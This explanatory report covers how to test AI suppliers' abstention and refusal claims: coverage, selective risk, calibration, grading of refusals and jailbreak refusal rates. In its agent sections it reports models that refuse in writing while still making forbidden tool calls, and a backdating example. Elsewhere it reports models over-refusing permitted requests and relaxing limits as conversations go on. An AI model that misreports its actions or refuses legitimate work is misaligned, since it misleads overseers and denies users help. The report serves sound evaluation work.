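# Verifying an AI system's claimed abstention and refusal policy under distribution shift

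## What a claim about declining to act says

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, do not carry out every request they receive. Sometimes a model replies that it does not know, or that its rules forbid the request. The companies that supply these models publish figures on how often each happens, and buyers and regulators use the figures to judge whether a system is fit for a job, often because they have little other evidence. Checking such a figure independently is difficult because the supplier measured it on one set of inputs under one set of settings, while the people relying on it have other inputs and often other settings.

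Whether a tester can check a claim depends on how the supplier worded it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. It distinguishes these from formal verification, in which a mathematical proof settles a technical claim with certainty, given some assumptions. Claims about declining to act are nearly always of the first kind, so testing can raise or lower their likelihood and can sometimes refute them.

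### Abstaining, refusing and leaving a step undone

A system *abstains* when it declines because its confidence in being right is too low. It *refuses* when it declines because a policy prohibits the request, whether or not it could answer. For example, a model should abstain when asked for the year of a minor treaty it cannot recall, and refuse when asked how to forge a payslip. The distinction is more complicated for software agents, which are models that act through tools, by sending messages, editing files or submitting forms. An agent can decline an action by leaving a step undone, with or without telling the user, and the reason may be low confidence, a prohibition, or just that nobody authorised the step.

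Abstention and refusal can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a child with kidney disease. The model may well be unable to determine the safe dose, and the operator's policy may also forbid dosing advice for individual patients. "I can't advise on that, please ask a pharmacist" is a sensible reply for either reason, and the wording does not show which one produced it. Logging the reply as an abstention lowers the share of questions the system answers, while logging it as a refusal improves the system's record of following its policy. A supplier who can choose the label afterwards can favour whichever figure looks weak.

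An agent can claim to refuse a task it has already carried out. Suppose a user asks an agent to backdate a form, and the agent saves the altered form, reconsiders, and ends by writing that it cannot help with backdating. The last message reads as a refusal, but the backdated form is still on the disk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test results published with that model, addresses this problem by grading the model's actions as well as its final response.

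An agent's doubt is harder to classify. Suppose an agent filling in a benefit application finds two different birth dates in the records and stops to ask the user which is right. The pause resembles an abstention because the agent is unsure, but it has already done most of the task, and a good clerk would probably ask too. Counting every such pause as an abstention penalises agents for being careful, but a tester who counts none of them will miss an agent that never submits anything.

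### Two invented claims and the rates in them

Imagine a supplier that sells a benefits-advice assistant to a city government. The assistant tells residents which payments they can get and how to apply, and its policy prohibits requests such as drafting a false declaration of income. The supplier makes two claims:

- Claim A: the assistant answers at least 70% of users' questions and is wrong in at most 5% of the answers it gives.
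- Claim B: the assistant refuses at least 99% of prohibited requests and at most 2% of permitted ones.

Claim A concerns abstention. A system's *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the assistant must answer at least 700, and if it answers exactly 700, at most 35 of those answers may be wrong. The promised minimum of 70% is a *coverage floor*. Without one, the supplier could meet the 5% error limit with an assistant that answers only questions about office opening hours.

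The *base error rate* is the error rate the system would have if it had to answer every question. Suppose the assistant would have got 120 of the 300 withheld questions wrong. Its base error rate is then (35 + 120) / 1,000, or 15.5%, so abstaining has cut the error rate in the answers users see from 15.5% to 5%. If the assistant had withheld 300 questions at random, its selective risk would on average have equaled its base error rate, and abstaining would not have helped. The benefit depends on which questions the system withholds, and the theory of selective prediction supplies an optimal rule for choosing them.

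Real disclosures do not always keep these quantities separate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that Mythos 5.1 "abstains less often than Mythos 5" when asked for facts from memory, and that it gets more of them right and more of them wrong. This result comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 41 topics on which the model answers from memory and a grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or an abstention. The headline score is the share correct minus the share incorrect, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A model could get that score by answering 57% of the questions, all correctly, or by answering every question and getting 21.5% wrong. The card also charts the three grades separately, and a tester of claim A would need that chart because coverage and selective risk cannot be calculated from the net score alone.

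Claim B concerns refusal, and its 2% is a limit on *over-refusal*, which means refusing a request that the policy permits. The claim needs both thresholds because an assistant could meet the 99% by refusing every request, or the 2% by refusing none. In practice, improving one rate can also worsen the other. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5, when used for coding, refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than the previous model but also over-refused more.

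### The kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or conditions on which someone tested a claim and those to which someone applies it. For the benefits assistant it could take any of these forms:

- New topics. The supplier tested on housing and unemployment payments, and then the city introduces a disability payment that appeared in no test question.
- A changed mix of old topics. Say the assistant is wrong in 3% of its answers on housing and 12% of its answers on disability. If four answers in five concern housing, selective risk is 4.8% and claim A's error limit holds. If the split becomes half and half, selective risk is 7.5% and the limit fails, although the assistant behaves exactly as before on every question.
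- New languages or formats. Anthropic ran its tests of single harmful requests in seven languages, from Arabic to Russian. The results are no direct evidence about Somali or Polish, or about a resident who sends a photograph of a letter.
- Long conversations and tool use. Anthropic's reviewers found that the same model sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn as a conversation went on. The pattern was not pervasive, but a test made of single questions could not have found it.
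- A changed *serving configuration*, meaning the settings under which a model runs, such as numerical precision, temperature (which governs how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, notes that outside testers who repeat a developer's evaluation may find results surprisingly sensitive to temperature or to small changes in a prompt.

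The results in Anthropic's September card give an estimate of how much configuration can matter. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to harmful requests 94.67% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% of the time on the claude.ai website with a near-final version of its system prompt. Its failure rate was therefore about eleven times as high through the API (5.33% against 0.47%), though over-refusal was higher on the website (0.34% against 0%). Among the five Claude models compared, Fable 5.1 ranked last through the API and tied for first on the website. Anthropic deliberately graded these replies strictly, so the absolute rates probably overstate the harm, but strict grading does not account for the gap between the two settings.

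### What a testable claim has to name

Claims A and B cannot be tested yet because the supplier has given only their limits. A tester also needs the supplier to specify a population of inputs, a serving configuration, an event to count and a confidence level.

The population of requests comes first because a refusal rate depends on the requests as well as the model. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's training to refuse), against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That 91.5% can't be judged against claim B's 99%, because the requests are different and deliberately hostile. The comparison between the two models also needs care. For a fixed set of jailbreaks in its system card, OpenAI explains that the prompts came from attacker models aimed at earlier GPT models,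 so lower refusal rates for older models were to be expected. The card includes a similar caution about its benchmark of difficult conversations drawn from real use: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

A model's name does not identify a configuration. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's two newest products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their main refusal tests without the filters used in service, so those results don't show how the whole product behaves. Adding the filters can also worsen some results. When Anthropic ran a separate behavioural audit of Fable 5.1 with its classifiers switched on, some conversations passed to an older model, which caused minor regressions on several measures.

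Choosing which event to count is harder than it seems. Anthropic's "harmless response rate" is the share of prompts for which the reply did not facilitate the requested harm, which is not the same as the share the model refused. In one test, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to make an injection safer. The model had refused the question as the user put it, but Anthropic's graders still flagged replies of this kind for their procedural detail.

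Handing a request to another model raises a similar difficulty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how outside testers dealt with this when Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis blended the substitute's answers into its scores. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The switch to the other model appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response, so a tester who read only the responses would have missed it.

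A limit without a confidence level does not specify how much evidence is enough. At 95% confidence, the tester uses a procedure that would pass a system in breach of the limit at most one time in twenty. Suppliers publish some margins of error, such as Anthropic's ±0.73 points on the 94.67%. Such a margin covers, at most, chance variation within one pool of prompts and one configuration, not distribution shift. The 0% for over-refusal has no margin, and finding no failures in a finite number of prompts does not show that the true rate is zero.

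With the gaps filled, the two claims might look like this.

| Part | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Population of inputs | A random sample of questions that residents typed in English between March and May | Prohibited requests that caseworkers wrote for each clause of the policy; permitted requests from a random sample of live traffic |
| Serving configuration | The live model version, system prompt, temperature and benefits database | The same, with all filters switched on |
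| Event to count | An answer that misstates whether a resident qualifies, or for how much; a bare referral to the helpline is an abstention | A reply that withholds all the help the policy prohibits; for permitted requests, a reply that withholds help the policy allows |
| Limit | At least 70% answered; at most 5% of answers wrong | At least 99% of prohibited requests refused; at most 2% of permitted ones |
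| Confidence level | 95% for each limit | 95% for each limit |

Other ways of filling in the table would be just as reasonable, and some would make the claim much easier for the supplier to meet. For instance, if the caseworkers wrote only blatant requests, 99% would be easy to reach.

### Averages, single inputs and rules

Claims A and B are both about averages, which can hide high refusal rates for particular kinds of request. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), stated that the new safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Both statements can be true because most sessions involve neither subject, so a biologist would learn little from the 5% figure.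 Similarly, if 2% of permitted requests to the benefits assistant come from people appealing against an accusation of fraud, the assistant could refuse all of them and still satisfy claim B.

A claim about every input is much stronger. One counterexample would disprove "The assistant never drafts a false declaration of income," and no finite number of passed tests can establish it. Some evaluations fall between an average and a universal claim. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the attacker gets a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model with a good average can still be likely to fail such a test. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, which would be consistent with claim B, someone with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

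A supplier can also claim that the assistant follows a rule, for example that it refuses a request when the policy prohibits it and for no other reason. Correct rates do not establish this, because an assistant that refuses any message containing the word "fraud" might meet both limits of claim B on a convenient set of requests without following the policy. Rules may also depend on things that the tester cannot see in the request. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more conservatively when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk, so a tester with a fresh account sees only how it treats users who have not been flagged.

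### How verifiable published claims are

Two audits have examined how far public documents allow this kind of checking. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 Hugging Face model cards (short documents describing a model) and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project that began at Stanford. On a three-point scale in line with the OECD's policy framework, only 38.1% of the claims were well-supported (interval 33.5% to 42.8%) and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well-supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The grades measure how well a document supports a claim, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true. Most of the documents were Hugging Face model cards, and the long system cards of the largest developers could well score differently.

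Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* came closer to those developers by examining 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. Chaudhury assessed whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. On a six-field rubric, about 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. Even if the 61 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. Neither audit isolates claims about abstention or refusal.

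The reasons for failure in Chaudhury's audit are more useful here than the percentage. The main ones were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol and missing access to the context of the evaluation. A supplier can fix the first two in writing, by naming the event, the population and the configuration, but a written description can't replace access. Even if OpenAI described its cybersecurity jailbreaks in full detail, an outsider would still need the prompts themselves to reproduce the 91.5%. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, acknowledges that repeating an evaluation can require a nearly identical version of the model along with the exact prompts and scoring rubrics, and that this is often difficult.

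## How selective prediction measures abstention

Claim A sets limits on both coverage and selective risk, and improving one usually worsens the other. Selective prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies this trade-off, defines both rates precisely enough to test. It can sometimes show from a single measurement that a claim is impossible.

### A predictor, a confidence score and a threshold

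A selective predictor combines a predictor f, which produces an answer f(x) for every input x, with a confidence score s(x). The score should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The system shows the answer if s(x) is at least some threshold τ, and abstains otherwise. In the benefits assistant, f could be the model that drafts a reply and s the rating from a second model that checks the draft. Residents would see only drafts rated at least τ.

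Many chatbots have no separate score, and the model just writes that it doesn't know. The theory covers them too because it needs only the decision. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) described a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied the same definition to deep networks. For an input X drawn at random from the population that the claim names:

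- coverage = P(g(X) = 1)
- selective risk = P(f(X) is wrong, given that g(X) = 1)

If a tester asks the system N questions and gets C right answers and E wrong ones, the tester estimates coverage as (C + E) / N and selective risk as E / (C + E). The tester needs only graded replies, so a supplier can't prevent the test by keeping the confidence scores secret.

Lowering the threshold lets more answers through, and the extra answers are usually less reliable. The *risk-coverage curve*, which also goes back to El-Yaniv and Wiener, plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Here are four points on an invented curve for the benefits assistant, using 1,000 questions and the same totals as before (35 wrong among 700 answers, 155 wrong if it answered all 1,000).

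| Threshold τ | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 0.85 | 700 | 35 | 70% | 5.0% |
| 0.55 | 900 | 95 | 90% | 10.6% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 155 | 100% | 15.5% |

The curve always ends at the base error rate, here 15.5%, because at full coverage the system withholds no answers. If the confidence score were pure noise, the curve would be roughly flat at that rate. If the score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, selective risk would stay at zero up to 84.5% coverage and then rise.

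Of the four settings in the table, only a threshold of 0.85 satisfies claim A, and it does so with no margin. Both parts of the claim must hold at the same setting. A supplier who quoted 90% coverage from one threshold and 2% selective risk from another would not have shown that the assistant can achieve both at once.

Researchers usually fix either selective risk or coverage and optimise the other. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes maximising coverage under a limit on selective risk from minimising selective risk with a coverage floor. Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first approach in 2017, and *SelectiveNet* (2019) took the second by training a network for a chosen coverage. Others summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues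 (2026) trained language models directly on that area and got a better trade-off than methods that train for correctness or calibration. The area is less useful for checking claim A, since two curves with equal areas can differ at 70% coverage.

### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining scores t, between 0 and 1. If the probability of being right is p, answering scores p on average, so the system should answer exactly when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule, from Chow's 1970 analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections.

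The same rule follows from a scoring scheme with penalties. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and zero for an abstention. These are Chow's payoffs with t subtracted from each, so the comparison between answering and abstaining is unchanged. At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Over 1,000 questions, the four settings in the table would score 52, 70, 40 and −5 points. The threshold of 0.85 scores highest, as Chow's rule predicts, and answering every question scores below the zero earned by always abstaining.

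Chow's rule also gives the best possible risk-coverage curve. At any given coverage, a system minimises selective risk by answering the questions with the highest p, because replacing one of them with a lower-p question increases the expected number of errors. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) credits this result to Chow, to El-Yaniv and Wiener, and to later work by Franc and colleagues.

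A 5% limit on selective risk applies to the average over all the answers given, so an assistant can meet it with a threshold below 0.95. In the table, the assistant meets claim A with a threshold of 0.85. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 adds 300 answers, of which 27, or 9%, are wrong, but the average is still 5% because the other 400 answers have a lower error rate. A resident whose question is among those 300 runs nearly twice the advertised risk. A promise from the supplier that the assistant answers only when it is at least 95% likely to be right would be a claim about a rule, and the assistant in this example would break it while satisfying claim A.

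### Calibration and ranking

Chow's rule uses the true probability of being right, which nobody knows for a given question. A real system uses a score in its place, which may be poorly calibrated or rank answers badly. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often answers are right, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. It *ranks* well if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, and a score can have either property without the other.

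Of the same 1,000 drafts, 845 are right and 155 are wrong. A score that gave every draft 0.845 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for abstaining, because no threshold could separate right drafts from wrong ones. A second score that gave each right draft 0.60 and each wrong draft 0.55 would be badly calibrated, since the drafts scored 0.60 are always right and those scored 0.55 are always wrong. But with this score, a threshold of 0.58 would let the assistant answer 84.5% of questions without error.

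Ranking determines the shape of the risk-coverage curve, and calibration determines whether a threshold chosen in advance gives the intended point on it. For example, an operator who applied Chow's rule to the second score with t = 0.85 would get an assistant that never answers. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Given some labelled examples, the supplier can rescale the scores without changing their order, which leaves the curve unchanged. Correcting poor ranking requires a better score or a better model.

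Common summary statistics can blur the distinction between ranking and calibration. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It measures only ranking, and is 0.5 for the useless score and 1 for the perfect ranker. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It is about 0.13 for the useless score and 0.18 for the perfect ranker. Terven and colleagues caution that the Brier score mixes ranking and calibration, so an improvement in it doesn't by itself show better calibration. A supplier's good Brier score is therefore weaker evidence for claim A than it appears.

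Confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. Kotte tested six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and the models tended to be most overconfident where they were most often wrong. Answering only when a raw confidence score exceeds 0.95 therefore guarantees very little about the accuracy of the answers given.

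Training can improve ranking. Terven and colleagues compared two scores for Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions. The baseline was the model's own estimate that its answer was true, recalibrated on 500 held-out questions, and the alternative came from a separately trained selector. Pooled over two thresholds, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Moving along an ordinary risk-coverage curve would have improved one rate but worsened the other, so the selector probably produced a better curve. The automatic grading required an exact match and can reject valid answers, but a partial human review upheld the result.

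### The least abstention any method needs

Even a perfect ranking can't bring the error rate down for free. Suppose a system has base error rate m and has to keep its selective risk to at most a, where a is smaller than m. Call its coverage c. Every wrong draft is either shown or withheld. The wrong drafts it shows make up at most a × c of all inputs. The wrong drafts it withholds make up at most 1 − c, because that is everything it withholds. Therefore

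m ≤ a × c + (1 − c)

and rearranging gives c ≤ (1 − m) / (1 − a). The system must abstain on at least (m − a) / (1 − a) of its inputs. It can do as well as this only if every draft it withholds is wrong.

For claim A, a is 5% and c has to be at least 70%, so m can be at most 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.30, or 33.5%. Out of 1,000 questions, the 700 answers may include 35 errors and the 300 withheld drafts could all be wrong, for a total of 335. If the base error rate exceeds 33.5%, claim A is impossible, however good the confidence score and however carefully the supplier sets the threshold. If a new disability payment pushed the base error rate to 40%, the assistant would have to abstain on at least 36.8% of questions to keep errors within 5% of its answers, so its coverage would be at most 63.2%. The supplier would need a more accurate assistant or a weaker claim.

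A base error rate below 33.5% doesn't show that claim A is true. At a base error rate of 15.5%, the bound requires abstaining on only 11.1% of questions. The hypothetical assistant abstains on 30%, more than the bound requires, because 180 of the 300 drafts it withholds are right. For answers graded only as right or wrong, Kotte attributes all such excess abstention to imperfect ranking.

Kotte's measurements show how high the minimum abstention rate can be. With a 10% limit on selective risk, a 72-billion-parameter model with a base error rate of 24% on a name-extraction task has to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with a base error rate of 42% on the same task has to abstain on at least 35.6%. On NQ Open, a factual question set, five models had an average error rate of 80.4%, so the minimum was 78.2%. Kotte recommends measuring the base error rate before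 attempting certification. This is good advice for testers too, because a rate clearly above the limit shows, with little testing, that the system can't meet the limit without abstaining.

That measurement may require the supplier's cooperation. If a separate filter withholds drafts, the supplier can hand them over for grading. If the model writes "I don't know", there is no draft, and the tester has to instruct it to answer everything. That instruction changes the serving configuration, and the resulting answers may differ from those the model would otherwise have withheld.

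### Why the coverage floor needs its own test

A system that always abstains gives no wrong answers. Its selective risk is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so no test can show that it exceeds a limit. The tester must therefore also check coverage, on the same sample and at the same settings, with a separate confidence level.

Published scores can also reward a model for never answering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Artificial Analysis's benchmark of factual recall, acknowledges that a model abstaining from every question would have ranked fourth with a score of 0, because only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%. Scores have risen a great deal since then, and a model that never answered would no longer rank near the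 top.

The benchmark's net score is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly. If a model has probability p of being right, answering adds p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive whenever p exceeds 0.5. A model tuned to this score should therefore answer even when it has only a 51% chance of being right, which would be far too risky for most benefits offices.

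### What the "hallucination rate" measures

AA-Omniscience also produces a figure that readers can easily mistake for selective risk. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and besides correct, incorrect and not attempted, the grader can mark a reply partially correct (accurate but at the wrong level of detail). The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

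incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate and selective risk both count wrong answers, but the hallucination rate divides them by all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined, while selective risk divides them by the questions it answered. The hallucination rate therefore describes how a model behaves when it lacks the correct answer, not how often its answers are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows.

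The original results show how much the two measures can differ. Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% of questions correct, and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, with 39% correct. Yet about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, against 56% of GPT-5's, excluding partially correct answers. These shares were similar because Haiku guessed much less often but also answered far fewer questions correctly.

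The figures from autumn 2026 differ just as widely. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum effort.

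For the three October models, the published numbers are enough to convert the hallucination rate, h, into a share of all questions. If A is the share of questions answered correctly, wrong answers make up h × (1 − A) of all questions. The table's accuracy for Opus 5.5 is inferred from its net score of 48. The last two columns again exclude partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
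|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |

If claim A applied to these questions, Argon would meet the error limit but miss the coverage floor, Opus 5.5 would meet the coverage floor but exceed the error limit, and Carbon would fail both. Each row is one point on a curve that nobody has published. Carbon might rank its own answers better than Argon does, or it might just know more or use a lower threshold, and we can't tell which from these figures.

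Converting GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate to selective risk requires an accuracy figure, and this example uses an invented one of 70%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would answer 700 correctly. Of the other 300, it would answer 177 (59%) wrongly and, ignoring partial answers, abstain on 123. Its selective risk would be 177 wrong answers out of 877 attempted, or 20.2%. With the same hallucination rate, the selective risk would be 6.2% if accuracy were 90%, and 37.1% if it were 50%.

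The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose this imaginary Astra withheld 100 of the answers it had been getting right. Its hallucination rate would fall from 59% to 44% (177 / 400), because the denominator counts every abstention, including those where the model would have answered correctly. Its selective risk would rise to 22.8% (177 / 777). A buyer looking only at the hallucination rate would see an improvement, although users would get fewer answers and a larger share of them would be wrong.

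The hallucination rate also depends on the questions. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's rate at 15%, with 50% of questions correct. A month later, the same model at the same reasoning effort had a rate of 4%, with 48% correct. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the benchmark to version 1.1, which dropped public questions and ones that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or mistaken ones. Argon's implied selective risk fell from about 13% to 4%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell only from 51% to 50% after the same update, so a tester could not have corrected for the new questions by scaling every model's figure by the same factor.

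## Deciding which replies count as abstentions or refusals

Every rate in claims A and B is calculated from labelled replies, so it depends on the labelling rules as well as on the assistant. Suppose the benefits assistant receives 1,000 prohibited requests. It declines 960 outright, returns a blank reply to 20, offers a harmless substitute for 12, and gives a warning followed by the prohibited help for 8. Its refusal rate is 96.0% if only outright declines count and 98.0% if blank replies also count. It meets claim B's 99% only if harmless substitutes count too, which brings the rate to 99.2%.

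Even a single study can use two rules for counting refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, counts a run on one benchmark as a refusal only if the task failed and the agent's final message contains a refusal phrase. On another benchmark, it accepts a refusal phrase in any message, so a run can count as a refusal even if a later attempt got the right answer.

### Replies that are hard to code

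The reply "I'm not certain, but you probably qualify for about $300 a month" hedges and then gives an answer. A resident could act on it, so the tester should count it as an answer and mark it right or wrong. Coding it as an abstention would lower coverage but could also hide an error. Other replies neither answer nor declare an abstention. Moon (2026) found in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that scores can depend heavily on whether the grader judges replies by their content or by a declared phrase.

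When a disclaimer precedes the requested help, researchers usually code the reply as compliance. Under the written rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a reply that gives harmful specifics counts as compliance even if it includes a disclaimer or a fictional frame, while a reply that contains only caveats, or covers the topic without the usable details, counts as a refusal. Partial help needs finer coding. The coding sheet in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) records whether a reply provides all, part or none of what the user asked for, or an alternative, and separately whether any of the content came before the model declined. Claim B requires this detail because partial help counts against the supplier on both prohibited and permitted requests.

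Blank replies have several causes. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate software and other environments, content filters stopped 3,696 replies from four Claude models. Another 90 replies had no visible answer for other reasons, and in 86 of these the model had used its whole output budget of 65,536 tokens. *GlobeBench* used the provider's stop signal to identify refusals, because the text alone was often not enough to tell them from other blank replies. Of the filtered replies, 24 contained some text, which in a test of claim B might already include the prohibited help.

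How these replies are scored can change a result substantially. *GlobeBench* counts them as failures, which gives Claude Fable 5 a success rate of about 7%. Excluding its refusals would raise the rate to 36.8%, but that rate would cover only the fifth of the items that the filter let through.

A referral can also be an answer, since "apply in person at the housing office" may be what the resident needed to know. "Please call the helpline" withholds help. A bare referral, like the painkiller reply described earlier, also leaves the reason for declining unclear. If the grader labelled every unanswered question an over-refusal, an assistant that only just met claim A, with 30% unanswered, would have an over-refusal rate 15 times claim B's 2% limit.

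*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only when the model explicitly declines on the grounds that the action is harmful or disallowed. It reports statements of inability ("I cannot") separately, and a reply can fall into both categories. People often disagree about a model's reason for declining. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), annotators choosing among 13 categories of refusal were unanimous in only 27% of cases, partly because many replies gave no clear reason. Two coders for *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) agreed on the reason every time in a set of 100 replies, but both were authors of the paper, so outsiders would probably agree less often.

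### Agents whose words and actions differ

Deciding whether an agent refused requires checking its tool calls as well as its final message. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models mock tools in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then checked both. In 219 runs, a model refused in writing but still made a forbidden call, even though the system prompt told it to verify authorisation first. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79.3%). The share was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

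The coding rules must specify which tool calls count as violations. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models a tool that fetches a web page. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls the models made for harmful requests. Fetching a page and then declining may do no harm, but submitting a false declaration does harm even if the model then declines.

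A model can also skip the tool call and still give a harmful answer. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from memory in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call. It was the safest of the seven models if we count only harm that followed a call, but the third worst, at 67.2%, if we count all harmful replies.

A refusal rate measured in chat may not hold for an agent. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests that five models had refused in chat and gave the models matched versions with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of these versions led to an unsafe tool call.

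### Keyword rules, model graders and human raters

A keyword rule flags replies that contain phrases such as "I cannot". It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared three automatic methods with a human consensus on 200 replies from 32 models.

| Method | Agreement with humans | Share of refusals found | Share of flagged replies that were refusals |
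|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 phrases | 77.5% | 56.4% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 89.4% | 97.7% |
| Model fine-tuned to detect refusals | 90.0% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

The two human annotators agreed on 90.5% of replies before resolving their disagreements, so the model graders did about as well as a second person would have.

Keyword rules do better where refusals follow a standard form. XSTest is a benchmark that includes safe prompts with alarming wording, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of XSTest replies, and a trained classifier agreed on 96.3%. Both figures exclude replies that divided the annotators. When those were included, the classifier's agreement was 89.5%. For abstentions, Moon compared graders with blind labels on 240 replies. A model grader matched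 the labels on 97.1% of them, and a rule-based grader on 83.8%.

The direction of a grader's errors matters as much as their number. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a human reader and a pair of model graders disagreed on eight replies, seven of which the graders classified as refusals and the human as compliance. A bias like this would make it easier for the supplier to meet the 99% in claim B and harder to meet the 2%.

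### The refusal-compliance audit of May 2026

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) show how much can depend on the choice of grader. They ran 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, producing over 7.1 million prompt-reply pairs. Two models from different developers, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

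The judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of r = 0.990. Correlation alone doesn't rule out one judge giving consistently higher rates, but the rates themselves were also close. On ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, the judges put Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal at 8.61% and 8.71%. For harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that drew an unsafe reply, the correlation was only 0.356. The judges disagreed mostly about replies with partial disclaimers or indirect help. One put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, so if claim B's 1% allowance applied to that measure, the model would pass with one judge and fail with the other.

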